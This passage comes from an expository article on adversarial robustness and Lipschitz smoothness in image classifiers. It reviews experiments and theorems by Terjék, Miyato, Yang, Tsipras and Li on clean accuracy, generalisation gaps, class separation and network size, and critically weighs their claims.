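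More and colleagues then ask how large the Lipschitz constant must be. Over all Lipschitz functions, the bound remains of order $n^{1/d}$ when attacks are considered. Among functions with a low loss under attack, the bound also depends on the attack radius. As the amount of data grows, this bound levels off at $(\sigma-\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon})/\rho$, which is 3 in the example, so in that limit it is weaker than the bound it refines. The paper has no experiments, and its bounds don't involve the number of parameters.

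### Clean accuracy with few labels

Terjék tested the penalty on a classifier in one experiment, using CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images. Another 45,000 images were used only for the penalty, which needs no labels, and a further 1,000 were used for validation. Terjék compared the penalty with Terjék's own run of virtual adversarial training. Both runs also used entropy minimisation, an extra term that rewards confident predictions.

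| Method | Validation accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual adversarial training, Terjék's run | 84.2 | 82.46 |
| Adversarial Lipschitz penalty | 85.3 | 83.54 |

The difference of 1.08 points is 108 of the 10,000 test images. Terjék calls it "not very significant" and does not report the variation between runs. He chose the penalty's settings after some experimentation but used one fixed set for the baseline. The baseline was also weak. Miyato and colleagues had reached 86.85 per cent accuracy with the same type of network, the same number of labels and entropy minimisation, which is higher than either of Terjék's runs. One known difference is that Terjék kept the learning rate fixed instead of reducing it during training. The experiment shows that the penalty works in this setting, but not that it beats virtual adversarial training.

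There is much more evidence that virtual adversarial training itself improves clean accuracy. Miyato and colleagues compared it with a version that uses random perturbations instead of searching for the worst direction. The table gives test errors in per cent. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and number of labels | No perturbation | Random | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
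| MNIST, 60,000 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 6.67 | 6.30 | 5.81 |
| MNIST, 1,000 | not given | 1.58 | 1.27 |
| MNIST, 100 | not given | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | not given | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | not given | 18.56 | 14.87 |

The search helped in every case. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the error by 0.5 percentage points with all the labels and by 3.7 with 4,000 labels. The larger gain with fewer labels makes sense, because smoothness lets a label spread to similar unlabelled images. In a toy problem with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points, the class boundary at first cut through clusters. The penalty was high there, and training moved the boundary into the empty space between the clusters.

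These results support searching for the worst perturbation, which Terjék's method also does. They don't show that dividing by the distance or setting a target constant helps a classifier. Terjék's method did best with a target of zero, and no run isolated the effect of the other changes.

### Smooth networks with large gaps

Networks trained to resist attacks can be smooth and still generalise poorly. Yang and colleagues found much lower Lipschitz ratios near test images in robust networks, and also compared accuracy on training and test data. Besides the methods already described, they tested a version of robust self-training that needs only labelled data. Robust self-training combines a loss on clean images with one on attacked images. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points.

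| Training on CIFAR-10 | Gap on clean images | Accuracy on attacked training images (%) | Accuracy on attacked test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 8.6 | 26.6 | 22.1 |
| Gradient regularisation | 14.2 | 25.3 | 21.3 |
| Robust self-training, weight 2 | 15.9 | 85.3 | 41.8 |
| Adversarial training | 16.3 | 93.4 | 43.5 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 14.5 | 91.2 | 48.6 |

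Adversarial training had a gap of 49.9 points under attack. The other methods' small gaps don't show that they generalise well, because their networks also failed on most attacked training images. Gradient regularisation, the method in the table closest to a Lipschitz penalty, had about as large a gap on clean images as TRADES. This is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' statement that gradient regularisation generalises much better than the robust methods.

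The gap depends on the dataset. Under attack, adversarial training's gap was 8.2 points on Restricted ImageNet and below 3 on MNIST.

Yang and colleagues conclude that imposing local smoothness on neural networks, at least by these methods, seems to hurt generalisation, though it helps linear classifiers. The table doesn't establish that smoothness is the cause, because adversarial training and TRADES also make the network fit a perturbed version of every training image, and a large network can memorise these images as well as the originals.

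The gap also doesn't mean that smoothness disappears away from the training images. Yang and colleagues measured their low ratios at test images, and Roth and colleagues found low singular values there after penalising the Jacobian only at training images. Neither comparison includes the ratio at training images, so we don't know how much it rises from training to test images. A network that is equally smooth at both can still fail on test images if its margin for the correct class is smaller there or if it misclassifies the unperturbed image.

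Yang and colleagues added dropout to reduce the gaps. It worked well on SVHN, where the gaps under attack fell from 24–36 points to 6–11, accuracy on attacked test images rose by 4 to 8 points, and the ratios fell for every robust method. The results on CIFAR-10 were mixed.

| Training on CIFAR-10, without → with dropout | Attacked training accuracy (%) | Attacked test accuracy (%) | Average worst ratio |
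|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.4 → 87.1 | 43.5 → 43.1 | 26.2 → 31.6 |
| Robust self-training, weight 2 | 85.3 → 73.3 | 41.8 → 40.2 | 23.8 → 34.5 |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 94.3 → 84.0 | 46.6 → 49.0 | 22.4 → 14.7 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 91.2 → 78.8 | 48.6 → 52.3 | 13.1 → 8.1 |

Every generalisation gap narrowed, but mainly because the networks did worse on attacked training images. Adversarial training and robust self-training lost a little accuracy on attacked test images and became less smooth, although the paper's text states that dropout made all the methods smoother. Only TRADES became both smoother and more accurate on attacked test images. Accuracy on clean test images rose by 0.2 to 1.7 points in all four cases.

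### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Robust networks usually classify fewer clean images correctly, and some researchers think this is unavoidable. The best-known argument for this is an example by Tsipras and colleagues. In it, one feature nearly always agrees with the label, and a small attack cannot change it. Many other features are each only weakly correlated with the label, but together they predict it more accurately than the first feature does. Suppose there are 1,000 of these weak features, each with a mean of 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses their average is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.2 towards the other class, that classifier is wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature resists the attack but is less accurate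 on clean data.

Yang and colleagues object that image classes don't overlap in this way. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, taking distance as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the smallest of these distances with the usual attack radius.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Attack radius |
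|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every dataset the distance between classes is more than twice the attack radius, so attacks on two images from different classes cannot produce the same image.

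If all classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and resists every attack of radius $r$. The proof gives each class $i$ the score

$$f_i(x)=\frac{\text{distance from }x\text{ to class }i}{r}$$

and chooses the class with the lowest score. Moving $x$ by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most that much, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. At an image of the correct class, that class scores 0 and every other class at least 2. An attack of radius $r$ can raise the correct score to at most 1 and lower the others to no less than 1, so at worst it produces a tie. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.106, more than three times the attack radius, and $1/r$ is 9.4.

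With ten classes, the theorem therefore allows a ratio of up to 94 in Yang and colleagues' measure, which adds up the changes in all the scores. The robust networks in their CIFAR-10 tests averaged between 13 and 28. Although the comparison depends on the scale of the scores, it suggests that these networks were smooth enough but lacked large, correct margins on new images.

Like the similar result of Huster and colleagues, the proof shows that a good classifier exists but not how to learn it. Computing the function requires the distance to every possible image of a class, including those nobody has collected. The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets, so closer pairs may exist outside them.

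Li and colleagues accept that the classifier exists but question whether a network of practical size can represent it. They prove that about $Nd$ weights, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to classify $N$ well-separated training examples with $d$ inputs each correctly under attack. But the size needed for low error on attacked test data can grow exponentially with $d$, even when a flat boundary separates the classes and the attack radius is arbitrarily small compared with the distances in the data.

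The construction places points on a regular grid within a flat surface, then moves each point slightly above or below it. Points above belong to one class and points below to the other, in any pattern. A linear classifier can separate the classes by which side of the surface each point is on. However, an attacker can push every point back onto the surface, which removes this difference. A robust classifier must therefore store the label of each grid position. With ten inputs and five positions along each of the nine directions in the surface, there are $5^9$, or about two million, labels, and each additional input multiplies the number by five.

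If the data lie on a surface of lower dimension $k$, the network size needed is exponential in $k$ instead of $d$, which is much smaller but still large. Li and colleagues conjecture that this lack of expressive power, not the training algorithms, causes the poor accuracy on attacked test images. However, their theorem is about the worst possible pattern of labels, and nobody has shown that the labels in real image datasets, such as photographs of cats and dogs, resemble it.

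Too little data is another possible cause. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* describes a 2018 proof that, for two overlapping Gaussian classes, learning to resist attacks on every input value can take on the order of $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as ordinary learning. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is 55. The record accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 came from training on a vast number of generated images, which also suggests that more data closes part of the gap. The measured separations make it unlikely that the image classes themselves force a trade-off at the usual attack radii, but they don't show how much data or how large a network is needed to avoid one.
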